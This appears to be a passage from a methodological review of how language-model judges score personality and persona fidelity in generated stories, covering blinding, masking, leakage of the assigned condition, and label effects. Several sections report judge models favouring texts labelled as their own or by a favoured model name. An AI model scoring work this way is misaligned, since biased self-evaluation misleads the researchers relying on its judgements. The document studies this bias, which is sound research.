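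| Judge model | Gained 10+ points after the stereotype edit | Unaltered baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 13% |

Li and colleagues say that the bias "strongly affects" the judges, but four of the five judges exceeded their baselines by only 2 or 3 points. The experiment had 400 samples spread over role-play, mathematics and creative writing, so 3 points is fewer than a dozen dialogues.

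It is also unclear whether the extra points were mistakes. Li and colleagues describe the added behaviour as true to the stereotype but at odds with the scene. If so, it shouldn't have raised the score. But their prompt asked for changes that were "reasonable and scene-appropriate", and a change that suits both the character and the scene may deserve a higher score. Every judge had the profiles, so we can't tell from the experiment whether judges without them would have added fewer points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a profile leads judges to reward stereotypes.

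Copying from the original scene had a much larger effect. When the edits inserted two to four of the scene's main events, 45% of dialogues scored at least 10 points higher with QwQ-32B as the judge, and 43% did with DeepSeek-R1. Some of that gain is legitimate, because the judges are instructed to assess how closely the simulated dialogue follows the original. A persona study could have a similar problem if the judge sees the persona description, because a story that repeats phrases from it might score higher for fidelity than one that shows the same character through what happens.

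Long instructions can also make judges miss flaws. When a judge had to check every dimension of quality at once, it found at most about 15 of the 20 separate flaws in a dialogue. Judges that checked one dimension at a time did not have this limit, but they tended to report one or two flaws in dialogues that had none.

### Computing fidelity from blind scores

Supporters of blinding can partly answer the argument about fidelity by comparing blind scores with the assigned persona afterwards. If the rater scores all five traits, a program can measure how far those scores are from the assigned profile.

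Suppose the introverted character in the miniature study has a full profile on the five-point scale, and a blind rater scores two of its stories.

| Trait | Assigned | Story about a quiet evening | Story about a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Conscientiousness | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Extraversion | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Agreeableness | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neuroticism | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average distance from assigned | | 0.4 | 0.8 |

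The quiet evening story is off by one point on two of the five traits, an average of 0.4. The party story is off by four points on one trait, an average of 0.8. If the program instead squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root, the distances are 1.4 and 4.0, because squaring gives more weight to a single large error. The formula affects how bad the party story looks, so researchers should choose it before they see the scores. If the persona specifies only extraversion, the other four traits should be left out, and the distances are then 1 and 4.

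If knowing the persona led a rater to give the party story a 3 for extraversion instead, the story's average distance would be 0.4, the same as for the quiet evening. The model would then seem to have followed its persona equally well in both stories.

The distance also depends on how the rater uses the scale. When Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B towards high extraversion, their judge gave it an average of 4.5, compared with 4.0 when they steered it towards high openness. Against a target of 5, the model looks less faithful on openness, but the judge may score that trait more strictly. Wigler and colleagues' correlations between blind scores and assigned profiles largely avoid this problem, because scoring everyone half a point too low on a trait doesn't change the correlation. However, the correlations require many personas and don't measure how faithful any single story is.

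A trait profile also leaves out much of what makes a character distinctive. Vetticaden and colleagues describe each type of witness with six numbers, including one for knowledge, and measure the difference between two types by the angle between their profiles. An inventive witness, who makes up answers, is 19.2° from a loquacious one, who knows the answers but talks too much. When they roughly convert the profiles into Big Five scores, which don't measure knowledge, the angle shrinks to 5.2°. Some other pairs move further apart, but a program comparing Big Five profiles would barely separate these two witnesses.

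Trait scores don't capture biography, so the story about the nurse who drives to her medical school reunion could match her assigned traits exactly and get a distance of zero despite the biographical error. The program can also reject a faithful story because of its setting. If a persona describes someone who is anxious but hides it at work, a calm office scene fits the persona, but the program will count its low neuroticism score as a failure. Researchers could set separate targets for work and home, provided they do so before they read the stories.

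To check biography as well, researchers can use two calls to a judge model. The first call scores the traits without seeing the persona. The second receives the character's life history, with the trait descriptions removed, and lists anything in the story that contradicts it. The life history may still hint at the traits, since a nightclub promoter is probably not shy, but expectations have less influence on a judgment of whether a character can drive than on a rating of how extraverted she seems. A judge model can do the two tasks in either order, but a human rater has to score the traits before reading anything about the character.

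## The case that hiding labels is not enough

A judge who hasn't seen the persona may still infer it from the story. Condition masking hides the label researchers gave the story, but the story itself should display the trait named in the label. If a model follows an instruction to write like an extravert, a good judge of extraversion can work out the instruction from the result. In a trial of a sleeping pill, by contrast, someone who reads the participants' diaries may find nothing that reveals who took the pill.

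In some studies, scoring the trait and guessing the condition are the same task. In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025), for example, the judge model labels each response "Introvert" or "Extrovert".

Judges identify the condition very well when the conditions are opposites. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) paired responses that expressed one end of a Big Five trait with either the right persona or its opposite. GPT-5.4 judged how well each pair matched, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the wrong pairs mixed up two different traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, the AUC fell to 0.78. Some of those pairs may not have been wrong, since a warm reply can suit both traits. But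 persona studies usually compare high and low levels of the same trait, where the condition is easiest to identify. If a judge can name the condition 95% of the time, hiding the labels removes only a tenth of the bias in the earlier equation.

### Two routes to a score

It is a problem if a judge uses the condition to set the score, but not if the judge can merely tell which condition an output came from.

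Suppose a story's narrator introduces herself to everyone at a concert and then invites the band home. A judge who scores her from her behaviour infers that she is sociable and gives her a 5. The judge may also realise that the story must come from the "high extraversion" condition, but the score doesn't depend on that.

In the giveaway route, the judge notices something that identifies the condition but shows little of the trait. The narrator might call herself "a naturally outgoing person", repeat a phrase from the persona prompt, or write in a style the judge has come to associate with one condition. The judge concludes that the story comes from the extraverted condition and gives it the score such stories usually get, even if the narrator spends the whole concert avoiding people.

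The table shows how two such judges might score ten stories from the miniature study. The model failed once in each condition, writing about an extravert who spends the evening alone with a crossword and an introvert who throws a party.

| | Extraverts' stories | Introverts' stories | Gap between averages | Correlation with assigned level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads the behaviour | 5, 5, 5, 4, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
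| Judge who spots the condition | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

Both judges report the same gap. The scores from the judge who ignores the behaviour correlate better with the assigned levels, because the stock scores don't reflect either of the model's failures. A researcher who checks blind scores against the assigned levels would therefore prefer the worse judge. A high correlation shows that the judge received information about the persona, but not how.

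Real judges probably score partly on behaviour and partly on expectation. A judge might recognise the condition from a phrase in the opening paragraph and interpret a later, ambiguous scene to fit it. The judge's written explanation might mention only the behaviour.

### Where giveaways come from

Persona prompts are full of trait words, and a model can easily repeat them. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), a study of questionnaires and behaviour by Han and colleagues, includes the instruction "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." Some stories in *PersonaLLM* named the traits the researchers had assigned.

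Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, measured this kind of echo. They gave four models a trait score from 1 to 5 with a description of the trait, then asked questions about preferences and outlook. Eight annotators rated a sample of 288 answers and highlighted the words that suggested each trait. About 16% of the patterns in the texts came from the prompts. Claude 3 Haiku sometimes stated its assigned traits outright despite instructions not to, so the researchers masked the direct references or cut material from those answers. Newer models may follow such an instruction better. But if the 16% is roughly right, most of what persuaded the annotators was not copied from the prompt.

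Steering gives the model no persona prompt to copy, but it can still change the model's wording enough for a scorer to recognise the condition without a label. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered models towards explaining things by analogy. At high strength, one model's uses of the word "imagine" rose from 0–2 to 37–40.

The judge in that study scored analogy, readability and correctness separately, and the researchers combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low. A response with a 5 for analogy and a 1 for each of the others gets 1.4, where an ordinary average would give 2.3. The method penalises repetition that ruins a text, but it would not penalise a fluent story that mentions twice how outgoing its narrator is.

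Style is harder to remove because it runs through the whole text. *Back in Style* (2026) cites work in which researchers used stylometry, the statistical study of writing habits, to tell role-playing model agents apart. Style can also change trait scores directly. When Nagao and colleagues asked for an emotional style, extraverted and agreeable characters tended to score higher on those traits. The same style lowered the scores of conscientious characters in casual chat, but not when they played salespeople or customers. If a steering method makes text more emotional, a judge might report more extraversion even though the character is no more sociable.

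### From a profile to a life story and back

*Stories of Your Life as Others* is the most thorough attempt to show that personality survives in generated text and a blind judge can recover it. Wigler and colleagues used the profiles of 290 people who had completed the HEXACO questionnaire and nine other scales, and had held recorded conversations with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers into a persona prompt of about 1,000 words. The prompt described each trait in ordinary language with concrete examples of behaviour, and included biographical facts from the conversations and a description of the person's appearance.

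GPT-4.1 then played the person in a 24-turn life story interview, which produced about 8,000 words on subjects such as childhood, turning points and plans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the interview without seeing the profile or the prompt.

Sonnet's scores had an average correlation of 0.750 with the original profiles (95% interval 0.730 to 0.768). Conscientiousness had the lowest correlation, at 0.682. When people take a longer version of the questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, the typical correlation is 0.887, so the judge's average was 85% of the correlation between a person's own two attempts. Results were similar when other models wrote or scored the text. With GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast as writers, the correlations ranged from 0.719 to 0.750.

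The scorer saw no labels, so the correlation of 0.750 is strong evidence that the stories carry information about the profiles. That information could come from vivid behaviour, diluted paraphrase of the persona prompts, or both. When Sonnet scored the prompts directly, the correlation was 0.882. The prompts state the traits plainly, so a judge could get roughly the same correlation from stories that paraphrased them.

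Wigler and colleagues also cite earlier studies that recovered personality from text written by real people, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.53. They warn against a direct comparison, because their stories were written to express a personality and ordinary text was not. The warning is fair, but this difference is also a problem for blind scoring, because a model given a 1,000-word account of a character's traits may make them obvious in a way that people seldom do.

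### What the controls exclude

Wigler and colleagues tested whether biography alone connected the stories to their personas. They used Gemini 3 Flash to remove the biographical details from every persona prompt and Claude Haiku 4.5 to check that none remained. A model was then given a story and five of these stripped profiles and had to pick the one that matched. Each story was tested with three such sets of profiles, for a total of 870 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly in 79.4% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in 79.0%, compared with 20% expected by chance.

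The researchers removed biography from the profiles, so a matcher can't pair a story with a profile by finding the same job or home town in both. This control rules out biography as the only link. But the researchers left biography in the stories that Sonnet scored, so Sonnet could still have used a narrator's occupation to guess at their personality.

The larger gap is that a matcher can still recognise paraphrases. The stripped profiles still describe the traits, presumably with many of the same examples of behaviour that GPT-4.1 had read before it wrote the story. If a profile mentions someone who rehearses phone calls and the story includes a rehearsed phone call, a matcher can connect the two without judging how anxious the narrator is. The four wrong profiles also came from randomly chosen people, so many must have differed from the right one in obvious ways. This control removed only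 one kind of surface cue, so it does not fully support Wigler and colleagues' conclusion that the stories carry personality "beyond surface-level cues".

Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the stripped profiles, matched 95.2% of the stories. Wigler and colleagues attribute this to the advantage of seeing its own work and treat the other two matchers' scores as the main result. If they are right, a matcher's accuracy depends on a profile's wording as well as the personality it describes. But Gemini may just be better at the task than the other two.

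The researchers also checked whether the stories contained text copied from the questionnaire. They compared every sentence with all 60 items using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. In about 2.3 million words of stories, no sentence scored above their threshold of 0.7.

Suppose an item reads "I feel comfortable talking to strangers at parties", which has eight distinct words. "At parties I always feel comfortable talking to strangers" contains all eight and adds one, so its similarity is 8/9, or 0.89, and the check would catch it. "I can walk into a room where I know nobody and be chatting within a minute" makes much the same claim but shares only the word "I", so it scores 1/21, or 0.05. The check can even miss an exact copy if the sentence around it is long enough. A sentence containing the whole item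 and ten other distinct words would score 8/18, or 0.44.

The result rules out sentences that consist of little more than a questionnaire item. On average, each story also contained 7.9 self-descriptions that overlapped with the items in theme. That isn't many in 8,000 words, but a judge might learn a lot from a few plain statements. GPT-4.1 saw the persona prompt, not the questionnaire, so comparing the stories with their prompts would have been a better test for echo.

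The third control splits the errors in the average scores into stages. Wigler and colleagues scored the persona prompts, which already overstated honesty-humility by 0.50 points and conscientiousness by 0.20. They then had models write life stories with no assigned personality. Sonnet scored these stories at 4.4 to 4.8 on honesty-humility, depending on the model, compared with 3.43 for the average participant. They estimate that GPT-4.1's default character would have raised honesty-humility by 1.78 points, but the persona reduced that increase by 1.41.

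The bias analysis rules out that the judge was just reading the writing model's default personality. Scores for stories without a persona also varied much less between runs than scores did across the 290 characters. But the analysis measures how far the average score is off, while a giveaway would help a judge tell characters apart. A judge that relied entirely on giveaways could produce the same pattern of bias.

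Some other results are more useful for telling the routes apart. Sentence length, word count and paragraph structure were almost unrelated to the narrators' traits, so the judge can't have relied on those habits of style. The one exception was that more open narrators had a more varied vocabulary.

The stories also contain behaviour that a trait word alone wouldn't supply. Other models rated how positive or negative each of the 24 sections was. These ratings varied more between sections for characters higher in emotionality, the HEXACO trait closest to neuroticism (correlation 0.303). The real people behind the profiles showed a weaker version of the same pattern across conversations with different partners (0.170).

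Nine of ten features, such as vulnerability and warmth, correlated weakly (0.131 to 0.268) between the stories and the same people's real conversations. Some of this correlation may have arisen because the prompts included biographical facts from those conversations.

I therefore expect a good part of the 0.750 correlation to reflect behaviour, but I base this on what the stories contain, and the study doesn't show what the scorer used. A simple follow-up would be to delete the eight or so self-descriptions from each story and score it again. Removing about eight sentences from 8,000 words would leave almost all of the behaviour in place, so a large fall in the correlation would suggest that the scorer relied on the self-descriptions.

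### Masking the topical words

Deleting words from a text before a judge scores it is called text masking. Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, used it to find out which words models rely on when they infer personality from writing by real people. The texts were 226 introductions that students had posted on a course forum, 2,468 stream-of-consciousness essays and 164 Facebook statuses, all by people who had filled in a Big Five questionnaire. Models classified each author as high or low on each trait, once from the original text and once from a masked copy.

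The masking program keeps punctuation, emoji, function words such as "not" and "the", and words that two published lists associate with emotion or styles of thinking. It replaces everything else, including all numbers, with underscores. In one essay, the phrase "as stress-free as possible and as happy as possible" keeps only "stress", "as", "and" and "happy". The program kept about 70% of the words in the essays and about 60% in the posts and statuses.

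The table gives the correlation between the model's classifications and the questionnaire results, before and after masking, in the main setting for each kind of text.

| Trait | Student posts (GPT-4o-mini) | Essays (GPT-5.4-mini) | Facebook statuses (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.045 → −0.035 | 0.168 → 0.158 | −0.020 → 0.066 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.026 → −0.111 | 0.220 → 0.121 | 0.163 → 0.088 |
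| Extraversion | 0.226 → 0.062 | 0.187 → 0.147 | 0.064 → 0.028 |
| Agreeableness | −0.036 → 0.045 | 0.151 → 0.150 | −0.016 → −0.027 |
| Neuroticism | 0.024 → 0.078 | 0.115 → 0.083 | 0.184 → −0.058 |

In the student posts, extraversion was the only trait that GPT-4o-mini could detect, and masking removed most of the signal. This drop was larger than usual. Across ten combinations of model and prompt, the median change was −0.078, and the number with a detectable correlation fell from seven to two. In the essays, conscientiousness lost almost half its correlation, while agreeableness and openness barely changed. The masked statuses averaged only ten words, so little can be concluded from them.

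The kept words probably explain part of this pattern. The lists include categories for affection, warmth, sympathy, anger and irritability, which cover much of what a reader needs to judge agreeableness. They contain much less about deadlines, work or plans, where conscientiousness tends to show.

Harbison and Goel also looked at how GPT-4o-mini explained its extraversion ratings of the student posts. When the prompt asked only for a justification, half of the explanations mentioned topics or demographic details. When the prompt told the model to use only writing style, word choice and language patterns, 32% still did. The extraversion result in the table comes from that stricter prompt, so the ratings depended on topical words even though the model was told to judge style. Explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but here the masking result supports them.

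Some of the topics were poor evidence. Under the looser prompt, the model mentioned sports and fitness in 14 explanations where it correctly rated a student as extraverted and in 14 where that rating was wrong. The model seems to have used a stereotype linking sport to extraversion that was of little use for these students.

No researcher had assigned a personality to the people who wrote these texts, so the fall in extraversion can't show that a judge was guessing an assigned personality. It shows that a judge's trait scores can depend heavily on subject matter, and that this dependence varies by trait and type of text. Both points probably apply to model output too, since the judge is the same kind of system whoever wrote the text. The sizes of the changes don't carry over, because these correlations were around 0.2 to begin with, far below the 0.750 for generated life stories.

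The masking rule would also need changing. It keeps categories such as "timidity", "warmth" and "order", so it would keep many of the trait words in a persona prompt while removing the concert and the babysitting. A researcher looking for echoes of the prompt would instead delete the trait words and keep the events.

Masking may also make a judge do worse simply because the text looks strange. Harbison and Goel acknowledge that a page full of underscores is unlike almost anything in a model's training data. Masking the same number of randomly chosen words would give a baseline. If the judge's performance on extraversion fell just as far, the drop would not be due to the topical words in particular.

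### Deleting the words of the persona

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, masked the words of the persona itself. They had Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, play people who rate photographs and paintings. Each persona was a short card with facts about a real rater, such as age, education and experience with art. The model gave every image a score and a one-sentence comment in character.

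The researchers then tested whether the comments revealed the persona. They trained a simple classifier, which saw only how often each word occurred, to predict one fact from the card: experience with art in one dataset, photographic skill level in another and interest in art in the third. They tested the classifier on personas it hadn't seen in training. Then they deleted every word that appeared on any card in the dataset, between 42 and 125 words per dataset, and trained it again.

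| Dataset | Fact to predict | Comments containing a card word | AUC before and after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARA (photographs) | Experience with art | 19.8% | 0.58, unchanged |
| LAPIS (paintings) | Interest in art | 5.1% | 0.70, unchanged |
| EVA (photographs) | Photographic skill | 0.3% | 0.70, unchanged |

Masking changed the AUC by at most 0.0003. When the model wrote comments without a persona, the classifier did no better than chance, so the images themselves did not reveal the answer.

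This does not prove that the comments expressed the personas without copying the cards. In EVA, only three comments in a thousand contained a card word, so masking removed almost nothing and the unchanged AUC is uninformative. The PARA result is more informative, because a fifth of the comments contained one. But as Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad point out, a persona with a high interest in art can say that it loves paintings without using a card word, and masking will miss it. Their classifier only counted words, so a judge model, which can recognize paraphrase, could presumably recover more.

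In EVA, the comments revealed the persona's photographic skill fairly well, but the scores differed between skill levels in the opposite direction from real raters' scores. A judge who read only the comments could have identified the condition and wrongly called the persona faithful.

Using another model to rewrite every response in neutral prose could remove paraphrase and style together, but it also changes the traits the text conveys. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) compared the personality inferred from people's own texts with that inferred from model-written versions. The model versions appeared about half a standard deviation (0.52) less extraverted and slightly more agreeable and open. An equal shift in every condition would not change the differences between conditions. But a rewrite that toned down extraverted responses more than introverted ones, which have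 little to tone down, would shrink the real difference along with the leakage.

Hiding labels is also not enough when the outputs are pictures instead of text. In *Trait Collapse in Text-to-Image Generation*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) listed 150 visible signs of personality, such as posture and gaze, and added the signs for a story character's traits to the image prompt. A judge model then inferred the character's personality from the picture and the plot, with all descriptions of personality removed. For two of the image models, adding the signs improved the match between the inferred and intended profiles by 0.10 and 0.11, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

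Tong and colleagues argue that this is inconsistent with the judge merely recognising keywords, which seems right, since a picture has no trait words to recognise. The judge could still be recognising stock signs. If the prompt asks for an open posture because open posture is on a list of signs of extraversion, and the judge has learned the same association, a high score shows only that the picture kept the sign. They tried to limit this problem by using a judge from a different model family that had played no part in making the list, but the two families may well have learned the same stereotypes from similar data. In written stories, the equivalent sign is an extravert who always turns up at a party. Whether that counts as behaviour or as a label in another form depends on how well the rest of the story supports it.

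### When a trait word is evidence

Supporters of ordinary blind scoring can reply that trait words are often real evidence. A listener learns something when a narrator in a life story interview says that she has always been the quiet one, and personality questionnaires consist mostly of such self-descriptions. If the score is meant to measure a text's impression on readers, the judge should see the same words they will.

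Deleting trait words can also damage descriptions of behaviour. "I'm friendly with everyone on my street" describes how someone treats their neighbours, but that information is lost if "friendly" is deleted. If the extraversion gap shrinks after masking, the researcher can't tell how much of the change comes from removing leakage and how much from removing evidence of the trait.

This is a good objection to treating masked scores as the true ones, but it is weaker when a study claims that a persona changed how a character behaves. *The Personality Illusion* reports a gap between self-description and behaviour, so a character's statement that it is outgoing is poor evidence for that claim, even if it is good evidence of how outgoing the character seems.

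Researchers can tell the judge how much weight to give certain words instead of deleting them, and existing judge prompts differ widely in how they do this. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) has its judge decide whether a concept is present in a text and point out references to it, including "minimal or awkward incorporations". That suits a test of whether steering had any effect, but in a persona study it would reward a character for naming its trait. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) tells its judge to look for a real change in meaning and not to reward a text merely for mentioning the target word once.

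*A Thousand Faces* (2026), a test of how well models persuade simulated people, takes a sensible middle position. Under its rubric, genuine self-description is relevant, but repeated words don't automatically raise the grade. For a disagreeable character, the judge is instructed to look at what the character does in the exchange, checking whether it states its own preference plainly or gives way, and not to demand insults. But instructions alone may not be enough, since a third of the explanations for the student posts still used evidence that the prompt had excluded.

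Breaking the judgement into parts makes the source of a score easier to see. In the method from *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, the judge separately assesses a response's goal, its stance towards the other person and its style of language. For a persona high in agreeableness, the judge decides whether the stance is warm and accommodating, blunt, or too mixed to tell. With Qwen2.5 as the judge, this raised the AUC for the difficult pairs from 0.69 to 0.76. If a persona scores well on style but badly on stance, it probably sounds like the character without acting like it. However, the judge has to know the persona to answer these questions, so the method suits measuring fidelity better than blind trait scoring.

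For trait scores, the most informative option is to have the judge score the original stories and masked copies in separate calls, and to report the gap between groups for each. Suppose the gap between extraverts and introverts is 2.5 points on the originals. If it is 2.3 on the masked copies, the masked words contributed little, although paraphrases of them may still affect the scores. If it is 0.8, most of the result depended on those words, and readers can decide whether such words support the study's claim. Either way, a separate guess test is needed to show whether the judge was guessing the condition.

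The list of words to mask has to be the same for every condition and include both ends of the trait, or the masking itself will treat the conditions differently. Stories by characters with an assigned personality will probably contain more trait words than stories by a model with no persona, so a judge could also learn to tell the two apart by counting the blanks. Replacing each trait word with a neutral word that fits the sentence avoids the blanks, but someone then has to check that the replacements haven't changed what the character does.

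## Does knowing the source or condition change the scores?

An experiment can isolate the effect of raters' knowledge by keeping the text the same and changing only what raters are told about it. *PersonaLLM* varied whether raters were told that an AI had written the stories.

### Telling people that an AI wrote the story

Jiang and colleagues first had to remove stories that named the narrator's traits. They had told the models not to mention their personality traits, but a search for words such as "introverted", "agreeable" and "neurotic" found at least one in 96.56% of GPT-3.5's stories and 31.87% of GPT-4's. They therefore used only GPT-4's stories for the human ratings, and picked one that had passed the search for each of the 32 combinations of traits. The search covered only nine words and phrases, so other explicit self-descriptions could get through, such as an unconscientious narrator's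 remark that colleagues "knew I wasn't exactly diligent when it came to planning."

Thirty-nine people in the United States rated the stories, with five raters for each story in each group. The table shows the result for the uninformed group first, then for the informed group, who knew that an AI had written the stories. The correlations are between the raters' scores and the characters' own questionnaire scores.

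| Trait | Correlation | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.64 → 0.42 | 3.22 → 3.29 | 1.36 → 1.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.33 → 0.32 | 3.42 → 3.67 | 1.15 → 0.84 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 → 0.20 | 3.86 → 3.76 | 1.05 → 0.92 |
| Neuroticism | 0.23 → 0.17 | 2.76 → 2.69 | 1.22 → 1.23 |
| Openness | 0.22 → not significant | 3.54 → 3.70 | 1.19 → 1.00 |

The label barely changed the average scores, but the informed raters' scores were less spread out for four of the five traits, and their extraversion scores matched the characters less well. Together, these two changes imply that the gap between the extraverts' and introverts' scores was roughly 40% smaller in the informed group.

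Only the drop for extraversion is clearly larger than noise. If all 160 ratings in each group were independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But each person rated a batch of eight stories, so the ratings weren't independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker. The raters also agreed poorly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha for extraversion of about 0.1 in both groups. That is surprisingly low beside a correlation of 0.64, perhaps because the calculation counted a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement.

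The raters' comments suggest that the label mattered because people have less reason to look for a personality in a story when they don't think a person wrote it. People in the uninformed group often speculated about the author, and one wrote that he "seems like he is not really fun to be around." People in the informed group were more likely to comment on how well the AI had done. They also rated the stories as less personal (3.99 compared with 4.32), although their ratings of readability, likeability and believability were about the same.

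Knowing that an AI wrote the stories made these raters report a smaller difference between conditions, whereas the usual worry is that informed raters will exaggerate it. Every story had the same label, so the label couldn't raise the extraverts' scores and lower the introverts', as a persona label might. Instead, it reduced T in the earlier equation, the gap a rater reports while believing the same thing about every story. A study that tells its raters about AI authorship may therefore understate how well its personas worked.

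GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also rated the stories with and without the label. Neither model's average moved by more than 0.21 points on any trait, and GPT-4's average for extraversion was 3.00 both times. This doesn't show that the label had no effect on the models, since the human averages hardly moved either.

### Model names and "your own" work

In most experiments with judge models, researchers tell the judge which model wrote the text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write a short blog post for each of ten titles. All three models then judged the 30 posts under four conditions: without names, with the right names, and with two different sets of wrong names. They chose the best post for each title and rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence,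 informativeness and conciseness.

Posts generally did better when labeled "Claude" and worse when labeled "Gemini", regardless of which model wrote them. Gemini chose its own posts 11% of the time when they were labeled "Gemini" and 51% of the time when they were labeled "Claude". Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time when they were labeled "Claude" and 18% of the time when they were labeled "Gemini". Labels shifted these choices by up to about 50 percentage points, but never shifted the ratings by more than 12% of the scale. Ten titles are too few for precise estimates, though a 40-point shift is hard to attribute to chance alone.

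A name like "Claude" reveals both the author's reputation and whether the judge wrote the text itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the two by leaving out the names. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients, such as a character or an event, from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Because every sentence came from the shared list, no judge could recognise its own prose.

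The researchers first collected blind ratings, then found 40 pairs per judge in which the judge had given nearly the same scores to one of its own selections and one from another model. The judge rated each selection again, sometimes labeled "your own selection" and sometimes labeled as from "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher on average with the "your own selection" label, while the true source made no detectable difference.

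All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label, but they moved away from their blind ratings in different ways. Six raised their scores under "own" and lowered them under "other". Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its scores for work labelled as its own, by 0.28 points. GPT-5.5 did not change its scores for work labelled as its own, but lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's by 0.34 points.

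A second experiment used 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten to make their style more uniform. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and raised novelty and excitement scores by similar amounts, but it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12 points.

In other settings, telling a judge that it wrote the text has lowered its scores. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, nine times with different descriptions of the author and once with none, for a total of 192,000 ratings. On average, three of the models agreed less with statements when told they had written them than when told nothing about the author. The fourth, o3-mini, agreed slightly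 more. Most of these shifts were small, and average agreement generally stayed above 85%.

### When revealing the names changes little

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The models then ranked all the answers to each question, with the source of each answer hidden. To measure self-preference, the researchers compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. If a model ranks its own answer third and the others rank it fifth on average, its self-preference is 2 positions.

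Self-preference averaged 1.22 positions, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest effect, at 2.94. The researchers repeated the ranking for a random 200 of the questions with each answer's author named. Self-preference on these questions fell from 1.24 positions without names to 1.15 with them, a drop of 0.09 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15), or about 8% of the original effect.

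Hiding the names therefore did not reduce the self-preference. The judges must have been responding to something in the answers, such as style or reasoning. They may have recognised their own answers, or they may simply have favoured answers similar to what they would write.

The names may still have affected the rankings in other ways. If every judge moved Claude Opus 5 up one place on seeing its name, the measure of self-preference would stay the same, because it subtracts the other judges' ranks from the author's. Saraf and colleagues found a similar effect, in which the name "Claude" raised a post's standing with all three judges. The results of the two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to.

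### Why the effects differ in size

The table puts the main results for judge models on a common footing by dividing each shift by the full range of its scale.

| Study | Label | Score | Shift | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saraf and colleagues | Model's name | Choice of best post | Up to 50 points | 50% |
| Saraf and colleagues | Model's name | Rating from 0 to 10 | Up to 1.2 | 12% |
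| Chae and colleagues, story ingredients | "Own" or "other" | Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.43 on average | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | "Own" or "other" | Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.20 on average | 2% |
| Ansari and colleagues | Model's name | Self-preference in ranks | −0.09 on average | 1% |

Some of the contrast arises because the first two rows show the largest shifts in their study, while the others show averages. The type of score also matters. Suppose a judge would rate three blog posts 8.4, 8.3 and 8.2, and a famous name adds 0.3 points. Adding the name to the third post changes its rating by only 3% of the scale, but moves it from last place to first. Labels can therefore affect results more when judges choose which of two stories is more extraverted than when they rate each story.

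A label probably influences a judge more when the judge has little other evidence. Twenty story ingredients are weak evidence of how original a story would be, whereas a medical answer contains claims that a judge can check. The effect also depends on the judge, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently to identical labels. The label's wording matters too, because "your own selection" gives no information about quality, but a judge might associate "Claude" with a certain level of quality.

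The last explanation matters most for persona research. A label adds little if the judge has already inferred the condition from the text, for example by working out from the first paragraph that the narrator is meant to be an extravert. If scores stay the same when a researcher reveals the condition, the judge may be ignoring it, or may have already guessed it and used it in the earlier scores.

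### People and models under the same labels

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, asked 556 people and 13 judge models to choose which of two versions of a story better fitted a given style. One version came from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same anecdote about a bus journey in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote the other version, for 30 of those styles. Some saw the versions without author labels, some saw them with the correct labels, and some saw them with the labels swapped.

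| Share choosing GPT-4's version | People | Judge models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Difference between true and reversed | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

People and models both preferred whichever version was labeled as human-written, but the label shifted the models' preferences 2.5 times as much. Each of the 13 models showed a larger effect than the people did.

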